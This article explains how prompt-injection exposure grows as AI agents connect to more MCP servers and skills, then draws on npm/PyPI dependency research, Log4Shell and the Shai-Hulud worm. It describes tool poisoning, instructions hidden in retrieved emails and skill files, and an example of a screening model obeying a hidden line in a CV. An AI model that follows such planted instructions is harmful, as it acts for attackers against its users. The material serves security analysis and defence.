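# How exposure to prompt injection grows as AI agents' tool ecosystems expand and interconnect

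## How agents take in tools, and how instructions get in with them

An AI agent is a large language model running inside software that lets it act as well as write. It can search a mailbox, query a database, edit files or book a meeting by calling tools, which are functions that other programs offer. The model calls a tool by producing a short piece of structured text. Much of what an agent works from reaches it through those tools, and strangers wrote some of it. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

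The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Agents have since gained many more tools, and those tools have come to depend on one another. Many of them connect through a single open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. How much more dangerous this makes prompt injection depends first on the path text takes through an agent.

### One request, step by step

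Suppose someone types "find the latest email from the wedding venue and put the booking in my calendar." The application they type into, called the host, runs the agent and connects it to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data through MCP. Despite the name, these servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. This host has two servers connected, one for mail and one for the calendar.

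1. The host runs a separate client, a small connector, for each server. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server returns every tool's name, the format of its inputs and, usually, a description in plain language.
2. The host puts those listings into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The user's request goes in too.
3. The model picks the mail-search tool, largely on the strength of its description, and writes the search terms. The client sends the call, and the mail server returns the venue's email.
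4. The host adds the email to the context. The model reads it along with everything already there, picks the calendar tool and fills in the date.
5. The calendar server confirms, the host adds the confirmation, and the model writes its answer.

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the same loop. Older accounts put a handshake between client and server before it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's 28 July revision removed the handshake and let clients cache tool lists, but the model still reads descriptions, calls a tool and reads the reply.

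MCP keeps servers separate. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the example, the calendar server receives a date and a title, but not the email. The host, however, combines the text from all its servers, so the model reads the email together with the calendar tool's description. The separation protects one server's data from another server's program, but it does not stop text from the mail server influencing what the model asks the calendar server to do.

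The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this human approval as the primary line of defence against agents' misuse of tools, and often the only one. The person approving sees the proposed call, but the text that prompted it may be many pages back.

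### Where outside text enters

Tool descriptions enter at step 2, before the agent has used any tools, and they come from every connected server, including those unrelated to the request. Prompt injection placed in a tool's own name or description is called tool poisoning. Willison points out that the model sees the description but the user normally does not. Checking the descriptions at installation is not enough, because the specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time.

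Replies enter at steps 4 and 5, and they can carry hidden instructions even when the server is not malicious. The mail server in the example delivers whatever somebody sent. Hidden instructions can also arrive in web pages, shared files and support tickets that a tool retrieves, and in what MCP calls resources, which are passive data that a server makes available for the model to read. Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in such material as if its user had given them. For example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's screening system to approve it, and the model scoring the CV complies.

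Skills are the newest way for instructions to reach an agent. A skill is a packaged set of written instructions for a kind of task. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a folder with one instruction file, plus optional scripts and reference material, which the agent loads when it judges that a task matches the skill's description. Because a skill file consists of instructions, a malicious instruction in it looks much like the rest, whereas any instruction to the agent would be out of place in an email.

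### Why the model cannot simply ignore instructions in data

Engineers have faced this problem before in ordinary software and, in several cases, solved it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control commands on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. Sending the commands over a separate channel, which was standard by the 1980s, put a stop to this.

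Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command.

A language model has no separate channel for commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database distinguishes instructions from data, while a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. A host can label an email as data, and developers can train a model to give such text less weight. Both help, but the labels are themselves more text, and the training makes the model less likely to comply without making compliance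 impossible.

For that reason David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy: a program with privileges that somebody without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that designers should therefore limit what a confused one can do. This is a reasonable judgement about how current models work. The lack of a firm boundary means that an injection always has some chance of succeeding, though that chance may be quite low for a particular model facing particular attacks.

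### Dependencies, direct and transitive

The booking example involves only two servers, both of which the user chose. Real tools bring other components with them. Picture a skill for writing quarterly reports. It tells the agent to use another skill, for spreadsheets, and to fetch figures through a database MCP server. The spreadsheet skill runs a script that needs a software package for reading spreadsheet files, and that package needs a further package for parsing XML, a common file format. With an arrow for "needs", the graph has two branches:

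- report skill → spreadsheet skill → file reader → XML parser
- report skill → database server

The report skill's direct dependencies, the components it names itself, are the spreadsheet skill and the database server. The file reader and the XML parser are transitive dependencies, which it needs only through other components. The person who installed the report skill also got these four components. A component's reach is the number of components that depend on it, directly or transitively, found by following the arrows backward. The XML parser has a reach of three.

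In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model skills as graphs of dependencies among skills, packages and outside services. Finding these dependencies takes some work because skills have no standard place to declare them. They may be mentioned in a sentence of the instructions or a line of a script.

Dependencies can harm an agent in two ways. The spreadsheet skill's instructions go into the model's context, so a malicious edit to them is a prompt injection. The XML parser adds no instructions of its own to that context, but its code runs on the user's machine, so an attacker who controls that code may not need to influence the model at all.

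### Exposure, success rate and consequence

When people ask whether an agent is "more at risk" from prompt injection, they may mean any of three quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

Exposure is the set of outside sources whose text or code can reach the agent, directly or through other components. It depends on how the agent is connected, not on how well the model resists injected instructions.

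The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. Each rate is measured for a particular model, host and set of attacks, and may not hold for other combinations.

Consequence is what the agent can do once it has complied with an injected instruction, which depends on its tools and permissions. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

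Each tool added to the booking agent changes its risk differently. A calculator adds one description and some short numerical replies, so exposure rises slightly and consequence hardly at all. Web search lets the agent read text by anyone who can publish a page. It increases the agent's power to act much less, though a request to an outside site can carry information out. A payment tool brings in little new text, but an instruction hidden in an email, which could previously disrupt a calendar, can now make the agent spend money. Only tests can show whether adding tools raises or lowers the success rate, because a longer list could distract the model from either the user's request or the attacker's.

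A reported drop in the success rate of prompt injections doesn't necessarily mean that fewer succeed. For example, if a new model cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, but its users connect so many more sources that it reads four times as many hostile messages, the number of successful injections doubles. If the users have also added a payment tool, each successful injection may do more harm.

So nobody can tell whether a tool is safe or dangerous by looking at it alone. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the project treats risk as a property of the session, not of any single server.

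### How many tools there are, and how many anyone uses

People find and install MCP servers and skills through public catalogues called registries. The MCP project launched an official registry in preview in September 2025, but most listings are in independent marketplaces, which have grown quickly. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) recorded the size of several marketplaces that year. Tang and colleagues collected listings from many of the same marketplaces for their October 2026 paper.

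| Marketplace | Servers listed in 2025 (Guo and colleagues) | Raw records in 2026 (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Glama | 7,675 | 61,213 |
| PulseMCP | 5,264 | 22,021 |
| MCP Market | 13,830 | 30,136 |
| Smithery | 5,625 | 10,338 |
| MCP.so | 15,704 | 17,858 |

Total listings across these five roughly tripled, from about 48,000 to about 142,000, and Glama accounted for more than half of the increase. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have counted differently.

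Tang and colleagues gathered 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 pointed to a repository that passed their checks, and merging records that led to the same repository left 124,267 distinct projects. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of most of these projects, or about twelve per server. Roughly 85% of the tools they could classify serve fields other than software development, such as finance, media and healthcare.

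Skills have multiplied even faster. Jia and colleagues put the number of public skills at 1.43 million in 2026, a ninefold increase in three months. In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 skill files in public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, though only 1,877,981 had distinct contents, because developers reuse skills by copying folders. The software company Vercel reported that its registry, skills.sh, reached a million skills in seven months; npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, took 117 months, according to *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), APIs.io's account of Vercel's report.

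These totals include many invalid listings. Guo and colleagues found that only about half of the 17,630 MCP entries they collected in 2025 were valid (they report both 8,401 and 8,656). The rest were placeholders, forks and abandoned projects. Tang and colleagues counted 89% of their entries as valid, but they used a more lenient test that excluded repositories that were inaccessible, empty or without executable code. Even by that test, only 57 of the 15,049 records from the marketplace AgentForge were valid.

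A project with real code may still not run. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 listings and tried to start 7,222 of them, about a third. It excluded remotely hosted servers, which may be in heavy use, along with forks, archived projects and listings with missing code. Of the servers it tried, 86.3% of those written in Python started, compared with 11.9% of those in Rust.

Counts of MCP servers exposed to the open internet vary widely. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026. A Censys snapshot from May gave more than 21,000 "MCP-related endpoints", but the increase looks more like the result of a broader definition than of a month's growth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes July scans that started from some 4,110 candidates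 and confirmed about 640 active servers, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. The number confirmed fell by 41.6% between two scans within 72 hours.

Use is also very uneven. On skills.sh, the top 375 skills account for 62% of the 280 million installs, and nearly half of all skills have exactly one install. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found a milder pattern on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, where the top tenth of skills took 46.93% of downloads and 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

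MCP still appears to be widely used. By July 2026 the main MCP software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, had close to half a billion downloads a month. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites PulseMCP's estimate of 67 million downloads of local MCP servers in April. Download counts overstate use, because automated systems can fetch the same package repeatedly, but public catalogues miss the servers that companies run internally.

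An agent's exposure depends on how many sources it takes in, so the size of the catalogue matters only indirectly. A new server on Glama doesn't affect an agent that never connects to it or to anything that depends on it. There is much less data on how many sources each agent takes in than on the size of the catalogue. Of the 341 MCP client applications that Guo and colleagues examined in 2025, 80.9% could connect to only one server and the other 19.1% to several at once. These figures count a hobbyist's client the same as one with a million users, so the share of people whose agents combined several servers may already have been much higher.

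## What research on npm and PyPI measured about dependency networks

Programmers have long built packages that depend on other people's packages, and researchers have been mapping these dependencies since the mid-2010s. Much of this work covers npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. It provides ways to measure how far a fault in one component could spread, and the same measures can be applied to skills and MCP servers that depend on other components.

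### Turning a registry into a graph

Each package has a manifest, a file that lists the packages it needs and which versions of them it accepts. To map a registry, researchers collect the manifests, make each package a node and draw an arrow from it to every package its manifest lists. In an npm example from *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (Kula, Ouni and colleagues, 2017), the code-checking tool eslint needs user-home, a two-line package that finds the user's home folder by calling a third package, os-homedir.

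*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defined several measures on this graph that later researchers reused. The measures are easiest to follow on a made-up registry with seven packages and three maintainers (the people with the right to publish new versions), named Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Package | Maintainer | Needs directly | Packages it trusts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
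| shop | Carla | web, forms | 4 | 0 |
| blog | Carla | web, text | 3 | 0 |
| chart | Carla | forms | 2 | 0 |
| web | Ben | log | 2 | 2 |
| forms | Ana | text | 1 | 2 |
| log | Ben | text | 1 | 3 |
| text | Ana | nothing | 0 | 6 |

The package `text` has a reach of six because all the others need it. Following the arrows forward instead of backward gives what Zimmermann and colleagues call implicitly trusted packages. Anyone who installs `shop` also gets `web`, `forms`, `log` and `text`, and has to trust all four.

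Both columns add up to 13, an average of 13 ÷ 7, or about 1.86. The totals always match because every case of one package needing another adds one to each column, but the individual values can be far apart. An attacker would choose `text` for its reach, while whoever installs `shop` has the most to worry about.

Zimmermann and colleagues count maintainers in the same way. Shop relies on four packages but only two maintainers, Ana and Ben. A maintainer's reach is the set of packages that depend on at least one package they maintain. Ana's reach is six packages, and Ben's is three (web, blog and shop). Someone who stole Ana's password could publish a malicious version of the text package and affect the whole registry.

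Another measure is the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies, which shows how much a manifest leaves out. The seven manifests here list eight direct dependencies between them. Some researchers count all 13 packages that installation brings in as transitive, which gives a ratio of 13 ÷ 8, or 1.63. Others count only the five packages that the manifests don't list, which gives 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly packages depend on one another. Four packages in the example have direct dependents: text has three, web and forms have two each, and log has one. The average is 2. Any two of the four differ by 1 on average, and dividing that difference by twice the average gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. It would be 0 if all four had the same number of dependents and 1 if a single package had them all. (This is the version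 that corrects for the number of packages, so that researchers can compare registries of different sizes.)

### How much one installation brings in

Zimmermann and colleagues collected the metadata of every npm release up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages, 5.4 million releases and 199,327 maintainers. They left out development dependencies, which only a package's own programmers need. The average package named 2.8 direct dependencies in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011. The number of other packages that an average installation brought in grew much more, to about 80. Installing them meant trusting some 40 maintainers, nearly twice as many as three years earlier.

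The growth paused in 2016. In March of that year, a maintainer removed left-pad, an 11-line package that pads text with spaces. The removal broke more than 5,000 packages that needed it, many of them through dependencies their maintainers did not know about. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the incident made programmers more careful for a while.

A typical npm package brings in far fewer packages than the average of 80. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) reported medians, using data up to January 2017 on more than 830,000 packages. Among packages with any dependencies, the median number of direct dependencies was 2 in Cargo (for the language Rust), npm and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET). When indirect dependencies were also counted, the medians were about 41 in Cargo, 21 in npm and 27 in NuGet.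 Some of the difference between npm's median of 21 and the average of 80 is due to 15 months of growth, but most of it is probably due to a minority of packages with very large dependency trees.

Decan and colleagues also found that as registries grew, the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies rose in Cargo, npm and NuGet but held steady in the registries for Perl, R, PHP and Ruby. By 2017 the ratio was two to three times higher in the first group. The researchers suggest two reasons. JavaScript has a small standard library, so programmers use packages even for basic functions. And CRAN, the registry for R, requires every package to work with the latest version of everything it needs and archives those that don't, which discourages maintainers from taking on dependencies. A registry's rules can apparently limit the depth of its network, though this makes more work for package maintainers.

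Kula and colleagues found that some very small npm packages had dependency chains as long as those of ordinary packages. They classed 47% of the npm packages they examined as "micro-packages", which have at most one function in the main file. Many micro-packages do little more than call another package, as user-home does.

More recent figures need careful reading because researchers count different things. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries, counting a package as transitive only if the project did not name it as a dependency. Maven, the main registry for Java, had an average ratio of transitive to direct dependencies of 24.7, against 4.3 for npm and 1.5 for PyPI. The npm projects averaged 84 dependencies in total and the Maven projects 80, so the two were almost equally exposed, although Arafat concludes that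 Java deserves more of the attention that npm has received. The ratios differ because npm projects name far more of their dependencies themselves, and Arafat's npm count includes development dependencies. The same choice may explain why Cargo, which had one of the highest ratios in 2017, has a ratio of only 0.97 here.

PyPI is harder to measure because a Python package can determine its dependencies during installation instead of listing them in advance, so Decan and colleagues left it out. Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues (2021) applied the npm measures to PyPI anyway in *I Know What You Imported Last Summer*, although only about 34,000 of 206,296 packages listed their dependencies in the metadata. They estimated that half of packages bring in at least 14 others, and that the average was 27 in 2019.

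Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, avoided this problem by trying to install every PyPI package they could find. The installations took about 17 days and succeeded for 378,573 packages, about 61% of those tried. The average package had 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The transitive figure counts a package once for each route that leads to it, so it isn't directly comparable with npm's 80. In the example registry, shop reaches text through both forms and log, so this method would count text twice. Two studies that set out to count distinct packages, one by Bagmar and colleagues and one by Arafat, found averages well below npm's.

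### The packages and people that many others depend on

In 2018, the five npm packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages depending on them, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. About 24,500 packages reached at least ten others, up from 9,500 in 2015, so influence was also spreading beyond the top packages. Zimmermann and colleagues put the average reach at about 230, which seems inconsistent with the average of 80 trusted packages per package. The two averages must be equal if they are calculated on the same dependency graph, so either they cover different sets of packages or one of them is wrong.

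In 2018, an attacker used social engineering to gain publishing rights for event-stream, a fairly popular npm package, and spread malicious code through it. Event-stream had a reach of 5,466, but it was not among the registry's most important packages, since 1,165 others had a reach at least as great.

In 2018, 391 npm maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Zimmermann and colleagues also estimated how many packages several maintainers could affect together. They started with the most influential maintainer and repeatedly added the one who reached the most packages not already covered. Twenty maintainers selected this way could reach more than half of npm. Finding the group of twenty with the greatest reach is computationally impractical at this scale, so the true maximum could be somewhat higher.

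The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, half the figure for all packages, perhaps because their developers try to limit dependencies. But 643 of them relied on more than a hundred.

Decan and colleagues found the same imbalance in all seven registries they studied. The Gini coefficient for direct dependents ranged from 0.77 in NuGet to 0.87 in npm, and it was rising in every registry. Fewer than 30% of packages had any dependents. In npm and RubyGems, Ruby's registry, 6% of the packages with dependents accounted for more than 80% of all dependencies.

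PyPI looks similar. Bagmar and colleagues found that its top five packages reached between 28,000 and 32,000 others, and the most recent data suggest that the concentration has lasted. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, mapped 718,750 PyPI packages in February 2026. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10 based on its recent activity, then estimated the effect on the registry if that score changed:

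impact = change in maintenance score × (reach + 1)

The added 1 is the package itself. They calculated this twice, once with every score raised to 10 and once with every score cut to 0. In both cases, 730 packages, about 0.1% of the registry, accounted for around 80% of the total impact. The formula treats a dependency five steps away as being as important as a direct one, which favours packages deep in the network. A model that discounted distant dependencies would probably show less concentration.

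*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) also describes a network that relies on a small number of hubs, mostly testing frameworks and general-purpose utilities. This is weaker evidence because the researchers built their sample outward from the 5,000 packages with the most dependents, so hubs were bound to be prominent in it.

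Known flaws are concentrated too. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) checked the versions in the dependency trees of 1,077,946 npm packages from a September 2023 list against public vulnerability databases. At least one known flaw appeared in 21.6% of the trees. Of about 1,500 different flaws, seven accounted for a quarter of all cases and 23 for half.

### What vetting a few of them would achieve

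Vetting the few maintainers and packages that so many others depend on should help a great deal. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this. In the first, npm trains and vets its most influential maintainers, confirming their identities and making sure they secure their accounts. In the second, npm reviews the code of each new release of the most important packages. Both simulations count vetted maintainers and packages as no longer a risk.

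In the example registry, packages trust an average of 1.29 maintainers (nine trust relationships divided by seven packages). Ana accounts for six of the nine, so vetting her alone lowers the average to 0.43.

In npm's actual dependency network, vetting about 140 maintainers halved the average number of unvetted people behind a package, and vetting about 600 brought it below five. Code review had to cover more packages than that for a similar reduction. Reviewing the top 300 packages halved the number of unvetted packages behind an installation, reviewing 1,500 cut it to a tenth, and reviewing 4,000 cut it to a twenty-fifth. Reviewing one new release of each of the top 400 packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines, and popular packages get new versions often.

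These results follow from how concentrated the dependencies are, and they assume that vetting works perfectly. A vetted maintainer can still lose an account. Zimmermann and colleagues note that in another 2018 incident, involving the package eslint-scope, attackers tried to steal maintainers' login tokens. The simulation is a good guide to where vetting should start, but it cannot predict how many attacks vetting would prevent.

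### Whether reliance on a few hubs makes npm fragile

In *Node package manager's dependency network robustness*, Hafner, Mur and Bernard (2021) removed npm packages one at a time, starting with the one that had the most direct dependents. With each package, they also removed everything that needed it. The first removal took out 29.7% of the network, 12 removals took out 60%, and 130 took out 80%.

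Those are shares of the largest connected part of the graph, which contained 782,332 of npm's 1,741,751 packages. As a share of the whole registry, the losses are about 13% after the first removal and about 27% after the first twelve. The simulation also assumes the worst case, in which every package fails when any of its dependencies fails.

Random failures did less harm at first because most packages have few or no dependents. But when Hafner and colleagues had removed a random 10% of packages, 69% of the network was lost, because random removals eventually include a hub.

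They still judge the situation "probably not alarming". They argue that serious problems in the most important packages are unlikely because companies and large communities of professionals often back them. They also see the trend as favourable, because the average share of the network that depended on the top 100 packages peaked in 2015 and then declined, and by 2021 the top 50 packages had fewer dependencies than the average package.

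The trend that Hafner and colleagues measured can be reconciled with the growth that Zimmermann and colleagues reported. Zimmermann and colleagues counted packages, while Hafner and colleagues measured shares of a network that was growing quickly, so a hub could gain dependents and still lose share. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible will care about the number of dependents, while the share is more informative for someone installing a package picked at random.

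The claim about strong communities has much less evidence behind it. The communities Hafner and colleagues looked for were clusters of related packages in the graph, not groups of people, and they didn't count the hubs' maintainers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that npm's 5,000 most popular packages had an average of 2.83 maintainers, which is more than the 1.35 for packages in general but still few. On PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues found that 311 of 730 high-impact packages (42.6%) had a single maintainer. Their method counts any project under a personal account as having one maintainer, so some of the 311 may have more. It also counts every member of an organisation that owns a project, including people who may never have touched the code.

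There is some evidence that maintainers look after important packages. Decan and colleagues found that packages with dependents received updates significantly more often than those without. Robinson and colleagues found that 83% of npm flaws had a fix available before they became public. But the median flaw had been in its package for almost five years when the fix came out.

A larger community of maintainers makes it less likely that a package will be abandoned or that a bug will go unnoticed. But each person with publishing rights is another account to steal or another person to deceive, so a larger team may also make a malicious release more likely. There is good evidence that npm depends heavily on a few packages, but the claim that their maintainers will keep those packages safe is mostly an assumption, and the maintainer counts from both registries weigh against it.

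### Reachable is not the same as exploitable

Every figure so far comes from counting dependencies, which shows only that a fault could reach a package. For an accidental flaw to do harm, the installation also has to include a version with the flaw, the program has to run the faulty code, and an attacker usually has to be able to feed it input that triggers the flaw.

The first condition alone makes a big difference. Mahon and colleagues checked PyPI packages against 67 known vulnerabilities and found 4,655 packages that require a vulnerable version and 141,044 that merely permit one, about 30 times as many. For the popular web library urllib3, 1,926 packages were certain to install a vulnerable version, and another 100,213 might, depending on what else was on the machine. Both totals are probably too low because the test covered only 67 vulnerabilities.

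None of these studies establishes whether a program ever runs the faulty code. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that for most of npm's history between 30% and 40% of packages relied on code with a known, unpatched flaw, but they warn that a program can include a vulnerable library without causing a security problem if it uses the library safely. The same caution applies to Robinson and colleagues' figure of 21.6%. Tsakpinis and colleagues suggest that a richer model could trace calls between functions instead of declared dependencies between packages. Sometimes the danger is as widespread as the dependency graph implies, as with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library that affected many projects whose developers had never chosen the library.

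Malicious code can do harm under far fewer conditions than an accidental flaw. An npm package can run a script during installation, with the user's own permissions, before any program has called its functions. Package code that runs inside an application has the same access as the rest of the application, because JavaScript does not isolate packages from one another. Reach therefore overstates the danger from an accidental flaw but is a much better estimate of the danger from a deliberate attack, at least among people who install the malicious version before someone removes it.

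The graphs can also understate the danger because they include only declared dependencies. Decan and colleagues point out that their data miss code that programmers copied into their own packages. Copying is common among skills, so a graph of their declared dependencies would miss even more.

For agents, reach measures exposure, not how often attacks succeed or what consequences they have. A hidden instruction in a widely used skill falls somewhere between an accidental flaw and an installation script. It has no effect until an agent loads the skill, and even then the model may not follow it, but unlike an accidental flaw, it doesn't depend on a program calling one particular faulty function.

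## How Log4Shell and self-spreading npm malware cascaded

A dependency graph shows the routes along which a fault could spread. Two well-documented episodes provide measurements of what did spread, how quickly, and how long it remained. Log4Shell was an accidental flaw in a Java library, and software that used the library inherited it. Shai-Hulud was malware that spread through npm in 2025 by stealing developers' credentials and using them to infect more packages.

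### A logging library that acted on what it recorded

Many Java programs use a library called Log4j to keep logs, which are running records of events such as logins and errors. As a convenience, if a message contained text in a certain form, Log4j treated that text as a request to look something up, possibly on another computer, and could load and run code it found there. It did not check where the text had come from. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, which draws on an interview with the Log4j maintainer Christian Grobmeier, explains that an attacker only had to enter the text somewhere the program would log it, such as a username field, a search box or a chat message in the game Minecraft. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

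Log4Shell closely resembles prompt injection. In both cases, an attacker writes text that a program is only supposed to record or read, and the program acts on it with its own privileges. The attacker only needs a way to get the text to the program and doesn't need an account on the system.

The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and the maintainers, mostly volunteers, released a fix within days. That fix contained a second serious flaw (Cimpanu, 2021, *Google: More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j vulnerabilities*), so developers who had updated promptly had to update again. Log4j now ships with the lookup feature turned off.

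### How much of Maven Central inherited the flaw

A week after the disclosure, James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google's Open Source Insights team surveyed every version of every package in the Java registry Maven Central. They found that 35,863 packages, over 8% of the registry's roughly 440,000, had at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. The average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2% of packages, but the median affects less than 0.1%, because a few advisories affect far more packages than the rest.

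Only about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages depended on Log4j directly. The other four-fifths inherited it through transitive dependencies.

Google soon added a lower figure of just over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the registry, as of 19 December. The count fell because the original advisory had named two components, log4j-core, which does the logging, and log4j-api, the interface through which other code calls it. The advisory's publishers then clarified that only log4j-core was flawed, so packages that used only the interface no longer counted. Repairs did not lower the count, which includes packages that have since been fixed. The lower figure better measures the flaw's reach, and it is still twice the average for an advisory.

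Both figures exclude software distributed outside Maven Central, including companies' private applications, and neither shows how many packages an attacker could exploit.

Java packages commonly inherit flaws this way. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Allison, 2025) examined about 4 million releases and found that about 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, while 46.8% had one through a transitive dependency.

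### Why depth slowed the repair

Suppose a payroll program uses a reporting library, which uses a database library, which uses log4j-core. When the Log4j maintainers publish a fix, the payroll program does not get it automatically, because Java developers usually specify one exact version of each dependency. The database library keeps using the old log4j-core until its maintainers specify the fixed version and publish a new release. The reporting library's maintainers then have to adopt the new database library, and the payroll developers have to adopt the new reporting library, so a delay at any step delays every step after it.

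In Google's survey, more than 80% of the affected packages had the flaw more than one level down. For a majority it was five levels down, and for some as many as nine.

The payroll developers can bypass the chain by telling their build tool to use the fixed log4j-core. Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, told Cybersecurity Dive in December 2021 that modern tools make this fairly easy if the new version works with the libraries in between and the developers know they are using Log4j. Fox said many companies were still trying to work out what their applications contained.

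Repair began quickly, and within a week 4,620 of the 35,863 packages (13%) had a fixed version. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) used a graph of 541,753 Java libraries to measure what share of the libraries that had ever inherited the flaw still did in their latest version. The share fell to 65% in the first three months, but took 308 days to reach 50%. It fell fastest among libraries that used log4j-core directly and more slowly at each further level of dependency.

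Fifteen months after Log4Shell's disclosure, developers were still publishing new library versions that contained the flaw, and 94% of those versions had inherited it indirectly. Of 9,220 reasonably popular Java projects checked on GitHub, 973 used log4j-core, and 392 of those (40%) still had a vulnerable version.

Some of the delay at depth may be harmless, because a library five levels up is less likely to run the faulty part of log4j-core and its maintainers have less reason to hurry. But the researchers found the same slow decline for Java flaws in general. By April 2023, only about 9% of the flaws they studied had disappeared from the latest versions of all the libraries that had inherited them. Release frequency seems to matter too, since *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that Java projects with frequent releases tended to deal with severe flaws sooner.

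Developers still download vulnerable versions of Log4j. In December 2021, over 40% of downloads were vulnerable. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) puts the 2025 share at about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. National shares ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) reports millions of vulnerable downloads a month, citing Sonatype's latest data.

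Download counts overstate use, but a measure of running software shows a similar pattern. IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that Contrast Security found 12% of Java applications still using vulnerable versions of Log4j in late 2024, about three years after a fix became available. The company also found that some of them faced more than 4,000 attempts to exploit the flaw each month.

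### A worm that used each victim to reach the next

Attackers could exploit Log4Shell in each vulnerable program, but the flaw did not spread to programs that lacked Log4j. A worm, by contrast, is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next without further help from the attacker.

The npm worm Shai-Hulud spread through people who both install and publish packages. When such a person installed an infected package, the malware ran during installation and collected any passwords and access tokens it could find on the machine. It published the stolen data in GitHub repositories labeled "Shai-Hulud", which gave the worm its name. If any of the stolen credentials allowed publishing on npm, the worm released infected versions of the victim's own packages, which then infected the people who installed them.

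A package's reach therefore doesn't limit the damage a worm can do through it. In the made-up registry of seven packages, Carla's `chart` has a reach of zero, so a fault in it should affect nobody else's package. But if `chart` is infected and Ana installs it to draw a graph for herself, the worm can use her account to infect `text`, which all six other packages need. The worm spreads through accounts as well as dependencies, and a dependency graph built from manifests doesn't show the accounts.

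GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. Nine days later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 500 compromised packages. On the same day, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported more than 180. Most likely, some sources counted packages and others counted versions. A SecurityWeek story summarised in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. But GitHub's own announcement also refers to more than 500 packages, so this explanation is uncertain.

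A second version of the worm appeared on 24 November and spread faster, partly because it could infect up to 100 packages for each stolen npm account. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined lists from seven security companies and counted 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions. Together, the packages had more than 20 million downloads a week. The last infected version that Datadog saw appeared at 18:00 UTC on 24 November.

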